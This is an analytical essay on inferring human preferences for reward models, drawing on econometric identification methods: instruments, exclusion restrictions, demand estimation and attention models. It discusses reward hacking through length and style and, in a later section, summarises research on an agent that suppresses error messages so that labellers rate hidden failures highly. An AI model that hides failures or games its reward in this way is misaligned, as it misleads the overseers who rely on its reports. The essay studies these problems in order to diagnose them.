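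All these results rely on an easily missed exclusion restriction, which is that the environment may affect where an action leads but not its reward. The size of the noise must also stay the same, since it sets the unit. In simulations, researchers guarantee both by construction. But suppose the lubricant costs 0.3 a month for every low-mileage engine the mechanic keeps. The log-odds with the lubricant would be 1.2, and an analyst who ignored the cost would conclude that high mileage is worse by only 0.06 and estimate the advantage of keeping a high-mileage engine at 0.10 instead of 0.7. The engine example has four equations and needs only three, so the extra one can serve as a check, but it would not detect this particular cost.

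### Could it hold for data about AI users?

The price notice is a reasonable source of information about how much subscribers care about the future. But besides annoying people, it could prompt them to use the assistant more while it is cheap, and cancelling is seldom final. Even if the exclusion restriction held, the developer would learn what a month of access is worth to subscribers, but not which answers made it valuable.

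Observing the same user under two versions of an assistant could tell the developer more. Suppose a user decides whether to type in some background before asking a question. With the old version, the background raises the chance of a correct answer by 20 percentage points, and with the new version by 60. She types it 40 percent of the time with the old version and 60 percent with the new one. If B is the value of a correct answer and c is the effort of typing, then

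0.2B − c = −0.41 and 0.6B − c = 0.41,

so B is about 2.0 and c about 0.8. The version must affect what happens after she types and not how tedious the typing is. A friendlier tone would be enough to break this. If the new version also reduced the effort by 0.4, the true value of a correct answer would be only 1.0.

The more serious problem is that an assistant can change what its users want. After a year with a version that drafts all her essays, a student may care less about writing well, or may have lost patience with any answer that requires her to think. Her reward then differs between the two environments. Sometimes the analyst can detect this because no single reward explains her choices in both. In other cases the analyst will find a single reward that fits all her choices but doesn't match what she wanted in either environment.

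One check is to give the user the old version again for a while. If she doesn't return to her earlier choices, her tastes, habits or beliefs have changed. If she does, a lasting change in taste is less likely, but the new version may still have affected her enjoyment while she was using it. If her tastes have changed, somebody has to decide whether the assistant should serve the earlier or the later ones. Her choices don't determine the answer, and a developer whose product caused the change is poorly placed to decide.

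Deadlines offer another kind of variation. A programmer may write careful tests with a week left but skip them with an hour left. The analyst assumes that the time remaining affects how long a test will be useful but not how unpleasant it is to write. Abbring and Daljord show that if rewards stay the same over time, comparing choices in the last two periods before a deadline leaves at most one possible value of the discount factor β, because only the present reward matters in the last period.

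However, people under pressure may find careful work more unpleasant, and managers may give urgent jobs to different programmers. The code also still matters after the deadline to someone who will have to maintain it. Cao and colleagues' theorem for problems with a fixed end covers that case only if the analyst already knows what each final state is worth. For a programmer, this means knowing the value of the finished program, which is a large part of what an AI developer would hope to learn.

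Road closures are probably the best of these cases. When a bridge closes, a left turn no longer leads to the same places, but the street on the left has the same hills and the same view. The closure must change where streets lead without changing what they are like to drive on. Diverted traffic can clog the remaining streets, but analysts can measure traffic and include it in the state. Drivers may also take a few days to learn the new layout. Roadworks are unlikely to change how much people dislike hills, whereas talking to an assistant every day might well change what someone wants from a conversation. A dataset as large as the one behind the Google Maps study presumably includes many closures.

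### Why one-off ratings say so little about the future

Most preference data for chatbots contains almost none of this variation. An annotator who compares two answers faces the same next task for the same pay whichever she picks. The bracket of transition probabilities in Abbring and Daljord's equation is then zero, so the equation holds for every β or for none. The Bradley-Terry formula has no discount factor.

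She may still be judging a clarifying question by the better answer she expects it to lead to. But the dataset doesn't record that expectation, and nothing in the task varies it while keeping the question the same.

A developer could create the missing variation by showing annotators the same clarifying question with different continuations. In one, the user's reply leads to a much better answer, and in another it makes no difference. This works only if the continuation doesn't change how annoying the question seems when it is asked, which is doubtful if annotators read the whole conversation before judging. Annotators would also be judging somebody else's wait for an answer. Users in real conversations wait for the answer themselves, so their decisions to reply or leave are better evidence, provided that the benefit of replying varies for reasons unrelated to what those users want.

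## Instruments and random assignment in preference data

Economists who study prices know that it is hard to find variation unrelated to what people want. Suppose a traveller chooses between two hotels, and her systematic utility is quality minus 0.02 times the price in euros. Hotel A costs 100 euros and has a quality of 4. Hotel B costs 150 euros and has a quality of 4.8 because it is quieter, a difference the analyst doesn't record. The utilities are 2 and 1.8, so the log-odds of choosing B over A are −0.2. An analyst who attributes the whole difference to price divides −0.2 by 50 euros and gets −0.004 per euro, a fifth of the true effect.

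Econometricians call such a price *endogenous*, meaning it is correlated with unobserved influences on the choice. Hotel owners know which rooms are quiet and charge more for them, so the analyst would find the same pattern in a larger sample.

An instrument can separate the effect of price from the effect of quiet. Suppose B's laundry supplier raises its charges, so B adds 10 euros to its room price. The hotel is as quiet as before, and the log-odds of choosing it fall from −0.2 to −0.4. Dividing the change in log-odds by the change in price gives the correct price effect, −0.2/10, or −0.02 per euro.

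The laundry cost has to meet the three conditions for an instrument. *Relevance* means that the cost changes the price. *Independence* means that the cost is unrelated to unobserved influences on the choice, which fails if the supplier raised its charges because a festival was filling the city. *Exclusion* means that the cost affects the choice only through the price, which fails if B also began to change the towels less often. The analyst can check relevance in the data. Data can sometimes cast doubt on the other two conditions but can rarely confirm them.

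### Car prices, costs and rivals

*Automobile Prices in Market Equilibrium* (Berry, Levinsohn and Pakes, 1995) faced the hotel problem with 2,217 observations of car models sold in the United States over twenty years. The data covered power, size, air conditioning and fuel costs, but not style, prestige or reputation. In an ordinary logit regression, an extra 1,000 dollars lowered the log-odds of buying a given car instead of no new car by 0.089. At the median price of 8,728 dollars, a 1 percent price rise would then cut sales by only 0.78 percent, so the manufacturer could earn more by charging more. The same was true of 1,494 of the 2,217 observations, which is inconsistent with manufacturers setting prices to maximize profit.

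With instruments, the coefficient was −0.216, which implies that a 1 percent rise in the median price would cut sales by 1.9 percent. The number of implausible cases fell to 22, and the estimated value of engine power went from slightly negative to clearly positive.

Berry and colleagues built their instruments largely from the characteristics of other cars. A car with many close rivals has to sell at a low markup, so the rivals' designs affect its price. Exclusion holds if a buyer's utility from a car depends only on that car. For independence, they assumed that the recorded characteristics of all the cars were unrelated to unrecorded qualities such as prestige. They call this a strong assumption. A manufacturer planning a prestigious car chooses its engine at the same time, so the two may be related.

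Changes in cost are easier to defend as instruments. *Nonparametric Identification of Demand without Exogenous Product Characteristics* (Borusyak, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of exchange rates in the countries where manufacturers build their cars. If a currency falls after engineers finish a car's design but before the company sets its price, the fall changes the price and nothing else about the car.

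Identifying demand depends more on instruments than on the logit formula. *Identification in Differentiated Products Markets Using Market Level Data* (Berry and Haile, 2010) proves that demand can be identified without assuming a particular noise distribution if suitable instruments exist and the unobserved qualities enter utility in a restricted way. A later review, *Identification in Differentiated Products Markets* (Berry and Haile, 2016), concludes that the main requirement is instruments for both prices and quantities. With 100 products, that means about 100 instruments for the prices and another 100 for the market shares. Economists usually take the second set from product characteristics.

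Borusyak and colleagues show that an analyst who only wants to predict the effects of price changes can allow for manufacturers choosing product characteristics in response to hidden demand. They build an instrument by combining random cost shocks with the characteristics, then subtracting the average value that the characteristics alone would predict. The characteristics serve only as clues to hidden demand, so the analyst cannot predict what would happen if they changed. AI developers usually want to predict that kind of change, such as whether people would still prefer an answer if it were shorter, so they need outside variation in the attribute itself.

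### What a reward model can see

An econometrician studying car purchases has no data on a car's prestige, even though it affects what buyers choose. A reward model receives the same prompt and answers as the labeller, so unobserved quality is a much smaller problem. However, the model can still attribute the labeller's choice to the wrong part of the text.

Kobalczyk and van der Schaar use potential outcomes to set out when causal effects can be identified from preference data. Each labeller would give a verdict on any pair of answers, but the developer sees only her verdict on the pair she received. Chen (2025), in *Reinterpreting demand estimation*, also uses potential outcomes to restate the usual assumptions about demand in markets.

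Kobalczyk and van der Schaar start with three assumptions. Consistency means that the recorded label is the labeller's potential verdict on the pair she saw. Unconfoundedness means that the prompts and answers labellers see are unrelated to their potential verdicts. Positivity means that every combination of prompt and answers has some chance of appearing. Together with the Bradley-Terry formula, these assumptions identify the reward gap between any two answers to the same prompt.

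Positivity is no help when applied to whole texts, because almost every text in a dataset is unique. If we also assume that a limited set of features, such as truthfulness and tone, captures everything about the text that affects the reward, we need only require that every combination of features can occur. A model can then predict the verdict on a new answer from verdicts on other answers with the same features.

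Even if all of this holds, labellers may make more errors with some writing styles than with others. Suppose they overlook a wrong dose 10 percent of the time in a plain paragraph and 40 percent of the time in a confident list. A reward model trained on their labels will learn that a wrong dose matters less in a list. The model's input includes the whole text and it predicts the labels correctly, but the labels misstate what people value.

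### Attributes that occur together

Kobalczyk and van der Schaar tested what happens when feature combinations are rare. They used UltraFeedback, a dataset in which an AI system scored answers for truthfulness and for following instructions. They defined the true reward as one quarter of the truthfulness score plus three quarters of the instruction score, and used it to label pairs of answers. Each reward model trained on 15,000 pairs without seeing the scores.

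The training sets differed in how strongly the two attributes were correlated. In the shifted test, the answer that was better on one attribute was always worse on the other.

| Correlation between the attributes in training | 0 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on new pairs like those in training | 69.3% | 68.3% | 67.8% | 67.6% |
| Accuracy on the shifted pairs | 64.5% | 62.0% | 59.7% | 57.8% |

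A developer who tested only on pairs like the training data would see a loss of less than 2 percentage points and miss most of the damage. Only pairs in which the attributes conflict can show how much each one matters. If the score differences are normally distributed, such pairs make up half of the data when the correlation is 0 and 14 percent when it is 0.9. The correlation in UltraFeedback as a whole is 0.63.

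Kobalczyk and van der Schaar describe this as a statistical problem rather than a failure of identification, because unlimited data would still contain enough conflicting pairs.

### When labellers write their own prompts

People who ask different questions may also prefer different kinds of answers. Suppose 80 percent of doctors and 20 percent of other users prefer a technical answer to a plain one, whatever the question. If doctors write 90 percent of the questions about rare drug interactions, technical answers will be preferred in 74 percent of those comparisons. If they write 10 percent of the questions about colds, the figure there will be only 26 percent. A reward model trained without data on who asked will treat this difference as an effect of the topic. It will score technical answers higher on questions about rare interactions, even when the user is a parent with no medical training,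 who has an 80 percent chance of preferring the plain answer.

Kobalczyk and van der Schaar studied an extreme version using Anthropic's dataset of helpful and harmless responses. Labellers who judged helpfulness wrote ordinary requests, while those who judged harmlessness tried to provoke bad behaviour. Anand Siththaranjan and colleagues had added synthetic labels for each group's prompts based on the other group's objective. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar used these labels to vary how often the prompt type matched the labeller's objective in 30,000 training comparisons.

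When the two always matched in training, three kinds of reward model reached 64 to 68 percent accuracy on matched test cases, but all fell below 55 percent on mismatched ones. When the two matched only half the time in training, accuracy on mismatched cases was 60 to 64 percent.

One of the three models used an adversarial method, in which a second network is trained to predict the labeller's objective from the reward model's internal representation of the text, and the reward model is trained to make that prediction harder. With 90 percent matching, its accuracy on mismatched cases was 58.9 percent, compared with 55.9 percent for the basic model. With 100 percent matching, it did slightly worse than the basic model, at 53.5 against 54.9 percent. The method helps a model learn when mismatched examples are scarce, but it cannot replace them when there are none.

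Both experiments used constructed labels, and the second also gave the models each labeller's objective, which ordinary datasets don't record. The experiments show how correlated attributes and prompts that labellers write themselves can mislead a reward model, but they don't measure how much this happens with real labellers.

Assigning prompts to labellers at random would break the link between the question and the person judging the answers, but most labellers would then judge answers to questions they never had. As a compromise, a developer could let users write prompts and judge the answers, then send a random sample of the same answer pairs to other people. The differences between the two sets of judgments would show how much the users' own tastes matter.

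### Sources of randomness that developers already have

Random assignment of prompts does not separate the effects of attributes that occur together. A developer might look for an instrument to separate them. To measure the value of length, for instance, the instrument would have to change the length of answers, be unrelated to labellers' tastes, and affect their verdicts only through length.

The random seed determines which of the probable words a language model picks. It is independent of everything about the labeller, but it doesn't predict length, because the same seed may give a long answer to one prompt and a short answer to another. Two randomly drawn answers to the same prompt also differ in facts, tone and wording. Comparing them is a fair test of the whole answers, but it doesn't identify which attribute made one win.

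Assigning models at random doesn't isolate the effect of length, because the choice of model predicts length but also changes too many other things. In *PRISM-X* (2026), an experiment on personalized fine-tuning, the personalized model's answers were about 297 characters longer than a baseline of 879. They also scored higher on sycophancy, relationship seeking and specificity. If users preferred that model, we couldn't tell which of these differences was responsible.

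Using many models wouldn't necessarily average out their other differences. *The Value of Personalization in Large Language Model Responses* (2026) estimates a separate constant for each of 105 models to capture persistent appeal that accuracy and observed style do not explain. Models that scored ten points higher on a benchmark index had constants 0.12 higher, enough to win 53 percent of comparisons with an otherwise identical response. The paper presents this association as descriptive, not causal. In a simpler logit analysis, the association with benchmark scores fell by about half after the researchers controlled for response characteristics, which suggests that better models also write and format differently. A model's typical response length is therefore a poor instrument, because it may be correlated with unmeasured strengths.

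Display order is easy to randomize, but it can't be an instrument for length because it doesn't change either answer. It directly affects which answer is chosen, through a framing effect. Developers should still randomize it so that they don't mistake the advantage of appearing first for quality.

Economists use randomly assigned court judges as instruments for prison sentences because some judges are harsher than others, so the assignment changes the sentence, which is the cause they want to study. Randomly assigning labellers does not provide a similar instrument for the text, because a labeller changes only the verdict, which is the outcome. Random assignment can still reveal hidden differences between people and remove the influence of the prompt's author.

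That leaves instructions to the language model, such as a request to be brief, which reliably change length and which a developer can assign at random. Suppose answers written without the request are 100 words longer than those written with it, and their log-odds of winning are 0.3 higher. Dividing 0.3 by 100 suggests that each extra word adds 0.003 to the log-odds. But if the longer answers also include a useful fact that adds 0.2, the extra words contribute only 0.1, or 0.001 each. A developer who relied on the first estimate would predict that an answer with 500 words of padding beats an otherwise equal answer 82 percent of the time, instead of the correct 62 percent.

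The error equals the value of the extra fact divided by the change in length, so it is larger when the instruction has less effect on length. If leaving out the request had added the same fact but only 20 words, the estimate would be 0.011 per word, eleven times the true value.

Comparing answers by their actual length instead of their assigned length, as a developer might do to repair this, would discard the benefit of randomizing, because a model told to write 200 characters is more likely to overshoot when the question is hard. *Off-Target Effects of Response-Style Alignment in a Korean 27B Language Model* (2026) avoids this mistake. It tests whether shorter answers explain why an automatic detector found fewer disclosures after a round of style training, by assigning targets of 100, 200, 400 or 800 characters and comparing answers by target. Varying the assigned length reproduced most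 of the drop in detected disclosures. The paper concludes that a change in verbosity is enough to produce most of the drop, but not that the training caused it by shortening answers.

### Congestion and waiting time

Users notice waiting time, but it doesn't appear in the answer that a reward model scores. Waiting time can cause the same problem as a hotel's price. If models that reason for longer give better answers, slow answers will win more often than they would if waiting were the only difference, and a naive analysis will underestimate how much people dislike waiting.

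*Worth the Wait?* (2026) deals with this by using congestion as an instrument, much as an economist might use a cost shock. One of its datasets is from compar:IA, a site backed by the French government where people vote on chatbot answers. After adjusting for the models, day and hour of the week, the paper finds no clear relationship between congestion and the topic, the number of earlier conversations a visitor had had, or the length of the answer, which makes independence more plausible.

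But the models' reasoning tended to be shorter when congestion was higher, with a coefficient of −0.091 and a standard error of 0.028. If shorter reasoning leads to worse answers, congestion affects votes through answer quality as well as waiting, and the instrumental-variable estimate will overstate how much people dislike the wait.

The second dataset, WildChat, contains ordinary chatbot conversations. With similar adjustments, users wrote shorter messages when congestion was high, which suggests that the users or their tasks were different. When the researchers compared only conversations within the same clock hour, the coefficient shrank from −0.276 to −0.017 and was no longer distinguishable from zero. A small difference in the share of American users remained. Such close comparisons can remove some failures of independence, but the researchers can check this only for characteristics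 they have recorded.

### Instruments as a remedy for reward hacking

Fokoué (2026), in *Causality as the Statistical Conscience of Artificial Intelligence*, proposes instruments as a "principled solution" to reward hacking. In his account, a reward model gives credit to surface features such as length, bullet points and a confident tone because they are correlated with quality in the training data. His remedy is an instrument that affects preferences only through the true quality of a response, and his example is a randomly assigned template that constrains the format independently of the content. The effect of quality would be

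covariance(template, preference) / covariance(template, quality),

which is the general form of the division in the hotel example.

The example does not fit the formula. If the template doesn't change the content, it changes only the format, which is supposed to be a surface feature and not part of quality. The denominator is then zero, and any effect on preferences comes through format, which the exclusion restriction rules out. If the template also changes the content, for instance by leaving no room for a caveat, it affects preferences through both quality and a surface feature, as the request to be brief does. Random templates could be a good way to measure the value of format, but they don't isolate the value of everything else.

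Fokoué simulates reward hacking but doesn't test instruments. He assumes that a hidden variable, user engagement, raises both content quality and length, while people care only about content. Because the reward model has a noisy measure of content, length helps to predict it, and an ordinary regression gives length a weight of about 0.53 even though its true effect is zero.

He then applies double machine learning, which uses flexible models to remove the part of each variable that other variables predict. He removes what length predicts from both measured content and preference, and the resulting reward does not depend on length. This is correct in a simulation where nobody values length. If people did value a fuller explanation, removing everything that length predicts would also remove that value.

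A valid instrument would still correct the weight on only one attribute, and only over the range in which the instrument moves it. We would learn little about 2,000-word answers, or about flattery, from an instruction that lengthens answers from 100 to 200 words. A language model in training can exploit any attribute that the reward overvalues, so the developer would need an instrument for each such attribute, just as Berry and Haile need one for every price.

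### Rewriting one attribute at a time

Kobalczyk and van der Schaar recommend a more direct approach, which is to generate two answers that differ in only one attribute and ask people to choose. This doesn't need an instrument, because the developer sets the attribute itself. In the example of the request to be brief, there would be four versions of the answer, with these rewards relative to the short version without the fact:

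| | Without the fact | With the fact |
|---|---|---|
| Short | 0 | 0.2 |
| 100 words longer | 0.1 | 0.3 |

Ordinary data come mainly from the top-left and bottom-right cells, since longer answers usually contain more facts. Comparing those two cells gives only the total of 0.3. Random assignment to all four cells lets the developer measure the value of the fact and of the extra words separately, and check whether the fact is worth less when a reader has to find it in a longer text.

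Making the versions is difficult because a language model that shortens an answer may also make it blunter or drop a qualification. *Revealing Side Effects of Using Style Features on Conversational Agents* (2026) looks for such side effects by asking models to adopt one of 13 style features and comparing the results on the other 12. The researchers gave each response a word budget to keep lengths similar, but say this does not rule out all confounding by length.

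The RATE method, which Reber and colleagues introduced in 2024 to audit reward models, corrects for some of these errors by rewriting each answer twice. For example, it shortens a long answer and then lengthens the short version. Comparing the two rewrites is fairer than comparing one of them with the original, because both contain the rewriting model's unintended changes. The correction is incomplete if those changes depend on the direction of the rewrite.

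"100 words longer" also describes more than one treatment. The extra words could be an example, a repeated point or an apology, and people would value them differently. The developer has to decide what to add before measuring the effect of length.

The effect also depends on the prompt. In *The Value of Personalization in Large Language Model Responses*, a response one standard deviation longer won 60 percent of the time on typical prompts and 66 percent of the time on prompts that scored one standard deviation higher on one of the study's measures. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar define the average effect of an attribute relative to a chosen distribution of all the other features, so a developer can change the average by changing the mix of prompts, even if people's tastes stay the same.

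### Statistical style control

Rewriting requires new judgements, while style control works on votes that people have already cast. The analyst adds the differences in style between two answers to the Bradley-Terry formula, extending the logistic regression that developers use to fit a reward:

log-odds = difference in model strength + weights × differences in style.

*MedArena* (2026), which ranks models by clinicians' votes, adjusts for length, headers, lists, bold text and the presence of citations. Its stated aim is to separate substance from "spurious presentation variations". But a citation lets a doctor check a claim, so the adjustment may remove some substance too.

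Suppose a fact is worth 0.2 and 100 extra words are worth 0.1, but the analyst records length and not facts. If every extra 100 words come with a fact, the regression will give those words a weight of 0.3. Removing the effect of length then scores the long answer the same as the short one, even though its extra fact is worth 0.2. Leaving the effect in gives 100 words of padding a score of 0.3 instead of 0.1. To find the right weights, the analyst needs a measure of the facts and enough answers in which the number of facts doesn't rise with length.

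This problem arises with real votes. *What Wins a Vote?* (2026) jointly estimates how formatting, length and language are associated with votes in the compar:IA data. It notes that when LMArena (formerly Chatbot Arena) added length and formatting to its ranking model, the ranking changed, but the analysis could not show whether style was a bias or a sign of quality. The study also compares adjusted rankings with outside leaderboards. Agreement with a capability test would be encouraging, but people may reasonably want a clear layout, which such a test ignores.

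Training on more votes does not reliably make style control unnecessary. In *WorldPM* (2025), a study of large-scale preference modelling, length mattered more than formatting. On some tests, the gap between models trained with and without style control stayed the same or narrowed with more training, which the researchers interpret as a sign that the model was overcoming its length bias. The gap widened in subjective domains.

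Other methods build the correction into the reward model. *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (2026) presents a reward model whose average score hardly varies with the length of answers to mathematical problems, with a standard deviation of 0.03 across length groups. Suppressing the effect of length is useful if length is irrelevant to the quality of an answer, but this result doesn't establish that it is. If longer answers were more likely to include a proof step that shorter ones omit, a flat score would be a mistake.

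According to *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026), a language model that can no longer gain reward from one attribute, such as length, tends to exploit others, because these attributes are correlated with each other and partly informative about quality. In one experiment, a length penalty during GRPO training shortened the responses but shifted the optimization pressure to other attributes. A developer who corrects for length therefore needs to repeat the controlled comparisons with answers from the newly trained model, including for attributes that caused no trouble before.

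## Separating what people value from what they believe, notice and get wrong

Suppose a labeller prefers an answer that recommends a dangerous dose of a medicine. She may not mind the danger, she may believe the dose is safe, or she may have stopped reading before reaching it. Even if a developer randomly varied only the dose and measured exactly how it affected her choice, all three explanations would still fit. Only the first is about what she values, and an AI system that served her well would treat the other two as mistakes.

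### Behaviour without a theory of error

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, prove that behaviour alone cannot separate values from mistakes. They describe a person by a reward and a *planner*, which is whatever turns the reward into behaviour, including all her biases and errors. For a chess beginner who often loses her queen, each pair of reward and planner in the table produces the same moves.

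| Planner | Reward |
|---|---|
| Pursues the reward but overlooks threats | Winning |
| Works like the first planner but pursues the opposite of the reward | Losing |
| Picks the move with the highest immediate reward | 1 for each move she actually makes, 0 for any other |
| Picks the move with the lowest immediate reward | −1 for each move she actually makes, 0 for any other |
| Makes these moves whatever the reward is | Nothing |

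Their argument has five steps:

1. A person's behaviour results from a planner and a reward, and an observer sees only the behaviour.
2. For any reward, some planner turns it into exactly this behaviour. The planner can simply ignore the reward, as in the last row.
3. Behaviour alone therefore rules out no reward.
4. Preferring simple explanations doesn't help, because some absurd pairs are about as simple as any pair can be, while the sensible pair is more complicated.
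5. The observer therefore needs assumptions about values or rationality that behaviour cannot supply.

For the fourth step, Armstrong and Mindermann measure a pair's simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes it. Any pair that fits the behaviour can generate it, so the pair's program can't be much shorter than the shortest program for the behaviour. Adding a few lines to the behaviour's shortest program is enough to describe any of the last three rows.

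Observing more environments doesn't necessarily help. We could infer the mechanic's rewards from his response to the new lubricant only because we assumed we knew how he turned rewards into choices. A developer can predict the beginner's moves from any row of the table, but has to know whether she is trying to win in order to help her.

I would question the claim that the sensible pair is more complicated, which Armstrong and Mindermann support with informal arguments and not a proof.

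They point out, for example, that irrelevant numbers change what people will pay for goods, and the effect seems stronger for chocolate than for wine. The sensible pair has to specify the strength of every such bias, but a program for the behaviour must also reproduce their effects. If the beginner's brain works out her moves from a wish to win, the shortest program for her moves may already contain that wish.

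Even then, we could not use simplicity to tell whether she wants to win or to lose. The second row is the first with two minus signs added, so the two programs have nearly the same length. We could tell if we made the mild assumption that people get what they want more often than they would by acting at random, but we still would not know which moves were mistakes.

Armstrong and Mindermann call such assumptions *normative*. They note that people routinely judge what others want and often agree, so people must already share some of these assumptions. But in experiments on the Allais paradox, a pair of choices between gambles, people disagreed about which choices were rational, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument for the other side.

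### Assuming that deliberation gets it right

One approach is to make the assumption about error explicit. *Decision Making under Dual-System Thinking* (Masatlioglu and Vu, 2025) models a person who deliberates with probability α and picks the option she ranks highest. Otherwise she chooses quickly, with probabilities proportional to how attractive each option is at first glance. Her first impressions can conflict with her considered ranking. Masatlioglu and Vu prove that choices from menus of two and three options determine α, the ranking and the relative attractiveness of the options.

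Suppose people choose A 52 percent of the time, B 18 percent and C 30 percent when all three are available, but choose B over C 62.5 percent of the time when A is missing. In the model, every deliberate choice goes to A when A is available and to B when it isn't, so the ranking is A, B, C. The split of 18 to 30 comes entirely from quick choices, and it implies that B would win 37.5 percent of quick choices against C. Then

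0.625 = α + (1 − α) × 0.375,

so α is 0.4. A developer who looked only at the three-option menu would have concluded that people prefer C to B.

The model rules out a chess player who wants to lose, because it assumes that deliberation picks the best option. Masatlioglu and Vu report that the model fits data on choices between payoffs at different dates better than logit and probit models. This is evidence that it describes choices well, but someone whose first impressions were sound and whose deliberation led her into mistakes would produce the same kind of data.

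Skalse and Abate describe Armstrong and Mindermann's problem as learning the reward and the behavioural model together from a single stream of data. A second kind of data can help, but interpreting it also requires assumptions. For example, if we ask a person what she believes, we have to assume she answers honestly.

### Beliefs mistaken for preferences

Suppose labellers compare a direct answer with a hedged one. The direct answer is worth 1 more because it is easier to use, but it does harm worth L if wrong. A labeller who thinks the direct answer is wrong with probability q chooses the hedged one with log-odds qL − 1. If labellers split evenly, qL equals 1. They may think errors are unlikely but serious (q = 10%, L = 10) or likely but minor (q = 50%, L = 2).

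The difference matters if the AI system knows more than the labellers. Suppose direct answers of this kind are wrong half the time. Labellers who knew this would choose the hedged answer 98 percent of the time in the first case and 50 percent in the second.

Economists often assume *rational expectations*, meaning that people's beliefs match the actual probabilities. Rawat and Rust call this a strong assumption. In this example, it would set q at 50 percent and L at 2, even if labellers believed that errors were rare but very harmful. In 2004 Charles Manski argued for asking people to state their expectations as probabilities instead. If labellers report a q of 10 percent, the developer can calculate that L is 10. If they report 20 percent but act on a belief of 10 percent, the estimate of L falls to 5.

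If the reward is known, an analyst can infer beliefs from choices. Suppose a tennis player always serves to the left, which gives her a 62 percent chance of winning the game, although serving to the right would give her 66 percent. If the analyst knows that she cares only about winning, she must be wrong about her chances. Without that knowledge, her choice could also mean that her beliefs are correct and she likes serving to the left enough to give up 4 percentage points.

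In *Disequilibrium Play in Tennis*, Anderson, Rosen and colleagues (2025) studied where professionals aim their serves. They rejected the hypothesis that all of a player's possible serving strategies gave the same chance of winning the game, and calculated that most elite servers could win significantly more often by serving differently. Rawat and Rust explain that analysts can identify servers' beliefs in this setting because they can reasonably assume a reward of 1 for winning the game and 0 for losing it. Analysts also have to restrict the form of those beliefs. The assumption about the reward would be wrong for a player who enjoys winning points in a particular way, but it is more credible than any comparable assumption about chatbot answers.

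A developer could create a similar situation by offering labellers bets on facts. If a labeller is indifferent between winning a euro if the direct answer turns out to be wrong and having a 10 percent chance of winning a euro, her q is about 10 percent. The developer could then use that belief to interpret her ordinary comparisons. These bets only work for claims that somebody can eventually check.

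### Labellers who see only part of the work

Labellers also have beliefs about what the AI system did. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) studies labellers who judge an AI agent from incomplete observations. In its main example, the agent's task is to install software, and the labeller reads a log. The agent can suppress error messages, so a log with no message could mean either that the installation failed or that the agent never attempted it.

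Suppose a failure with a visible error is worth −5, a failure with a hidden error is worth −8 because nobody knows there is something to fix, and not attempting the installation is worth 0. If the labeller thinks there is a 25 percent chance that a silent log hides a failure, and that otherwise no installation was attempted, she values the silent log at 0.25 × (−8) + 0.75 × 0 = −2 and prefers it to the visible error. A reward model fitted as if she saw everything will score the hidden failure 3 higher than the visible one, although its true value is 3 lower. She would prefer the visible error only if she thought the chance of a hidden failure was above 62.5 percent.

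Lang and colleagues call this *deceptive inflation*. The opposite fault is *overjustification*, in which the agent gives up some of what the labeller values in order to look better. For example, it might produce a long log, which she dislikes, because she would otherwise assume it had skipped a step. They prove that if the same events always look the same to the labeller, and training replaces a truly optimal policy with one that only looks optimal, the new policy must have at least one of these faults.

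Knowing the labeller's beliefs helps, but not always enough. In the software example, a successful installation leaves the same log whether or not the agent suppressed errors. Suppose the labeller thinks it did so in 10 percent of successful cases, and she values the log at 6. Then

0.9 × (value of success without suppression) + 0.1 × (value of success with suppression) = 6.

Both values could be 6, or they could be 5 and 15. An agent trained on the second pair would suppress errors to try to earn 15. More comparisons can't rule out the second pair, because she never sees the two cases separately. Lang and colleagues show that, in general, her feedback can't rule out any change in the rewards that averages to zero under her beliefs for everything she might observe.

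Sometimes no such change is possible. In Lang and colleagues' example of the long log, the way rewards add up over time leaves only one solution, up to a constant. Small errors in the assumed beliefs then cause only small errors in the inferred reward. Training that accounted for the labeller's beliefs found the best policy in three of four simulated settings, while standard training found it in none. Lang and colleagues attribute one of these successes to luck, because their theory predicted that some ambiguity would remain.

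Real labellers do not form beliefs about every step an agent might have taken. A follow-up, *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (2025), therefore describes beliefs in terms of features of the agent's behaviour. It also shows that many belief models can represent the same feedback. One of them has the true reward built in, so a developer who assumed that model was known would be assuming the reward they were trying to learn.

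Another option is to make labellers rely less on their own predictions. *RLHS* (2025) has them judge a conversation after they learn its simulated outcome, such as whether a product the chatbot recommended met the buyer's needs. Their judgments then depend more on the accuracy of the simulation.

### Options and errors that people never notice

Economists face a similar problem when customers do not consider every option. An electricity customer who stays with an expensive supplier may like it, or may never have looked at the others. A solution is to find one variable that affects which options people consider but not how much they like them, and another that does the reverse. The two assumptions of no effect are exclusion restrictions.

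In 2021 Jason Abaluck and Abi Adams-Prassl showed that choices can sometimes reveal attention without such variables. Suppose half of customers compare their current supplier with a rival, and half of those switch, so the rival gets 25 percent. If the rival cuts its price by an amount worth 1 unit of utility, 73 percent of those who compare will switch, and its share rises to 37 percent. Suppose instead that the current supplier raises its price by the same amount. If everyone always compared, the two changes would have the same effect, because only the price difference would matter. But if the increase prompts 80 percent of customers to compare, the rival's share rises to 58 percent. The gap between 37 and 58 percent shows that attention increased. This version of the argument still assumes that attention depends only on the current supplier.

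*Heterogeneous Choice Sets and Preferences* (Barseghyan, Coughlin and colleagues, 2021) makes the weaker assumption that everyone considers at least some minimum number of options. If there are five options and each person considers at least three, her choice must be one of her top three. The method therefore only partially identifies preferences. The paper applies it to car insurance, where earlier studies had inferred implausibly strong risk aversion from the deductibles people chose. Low risk aversion could explain the same choices if households did not consider every deductible. More than three in four households must have overlooked some options for the model to explain their choices.

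When labellers compare only two answers, assuming that everyone considers at least two options means assuming that everyone read both. But Barseghyan and colleagues also allow some people to consider only one option, as long as there is a known limit on their share. Suppose 60 percent of labellers choose answer A, and at most 20 percent read only one answer. Then between 50 and 75 percent of those who read both must prefer A.

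A labeller who skims may also miss something inside an answer. To measure this, a developer could put the same wrong dose in the first paragraph of some answers and the last paragraph of others, and pair each with a corrected version. Suppose labellers choose the corrected version 90 percent of the time when the error is at the top and 66 percent when it is at the end. If everyone notices the error at the top, and those who miss it choose at random, the share n who notice it at the end satisfies

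0.9n + 0.5(1 − n) = 0.66,

so n is 40 percent. A Bradley-Terry model trained only on errors at the end would estimate a reward gap of 0.66, compared with 2.20 for errors at the top.

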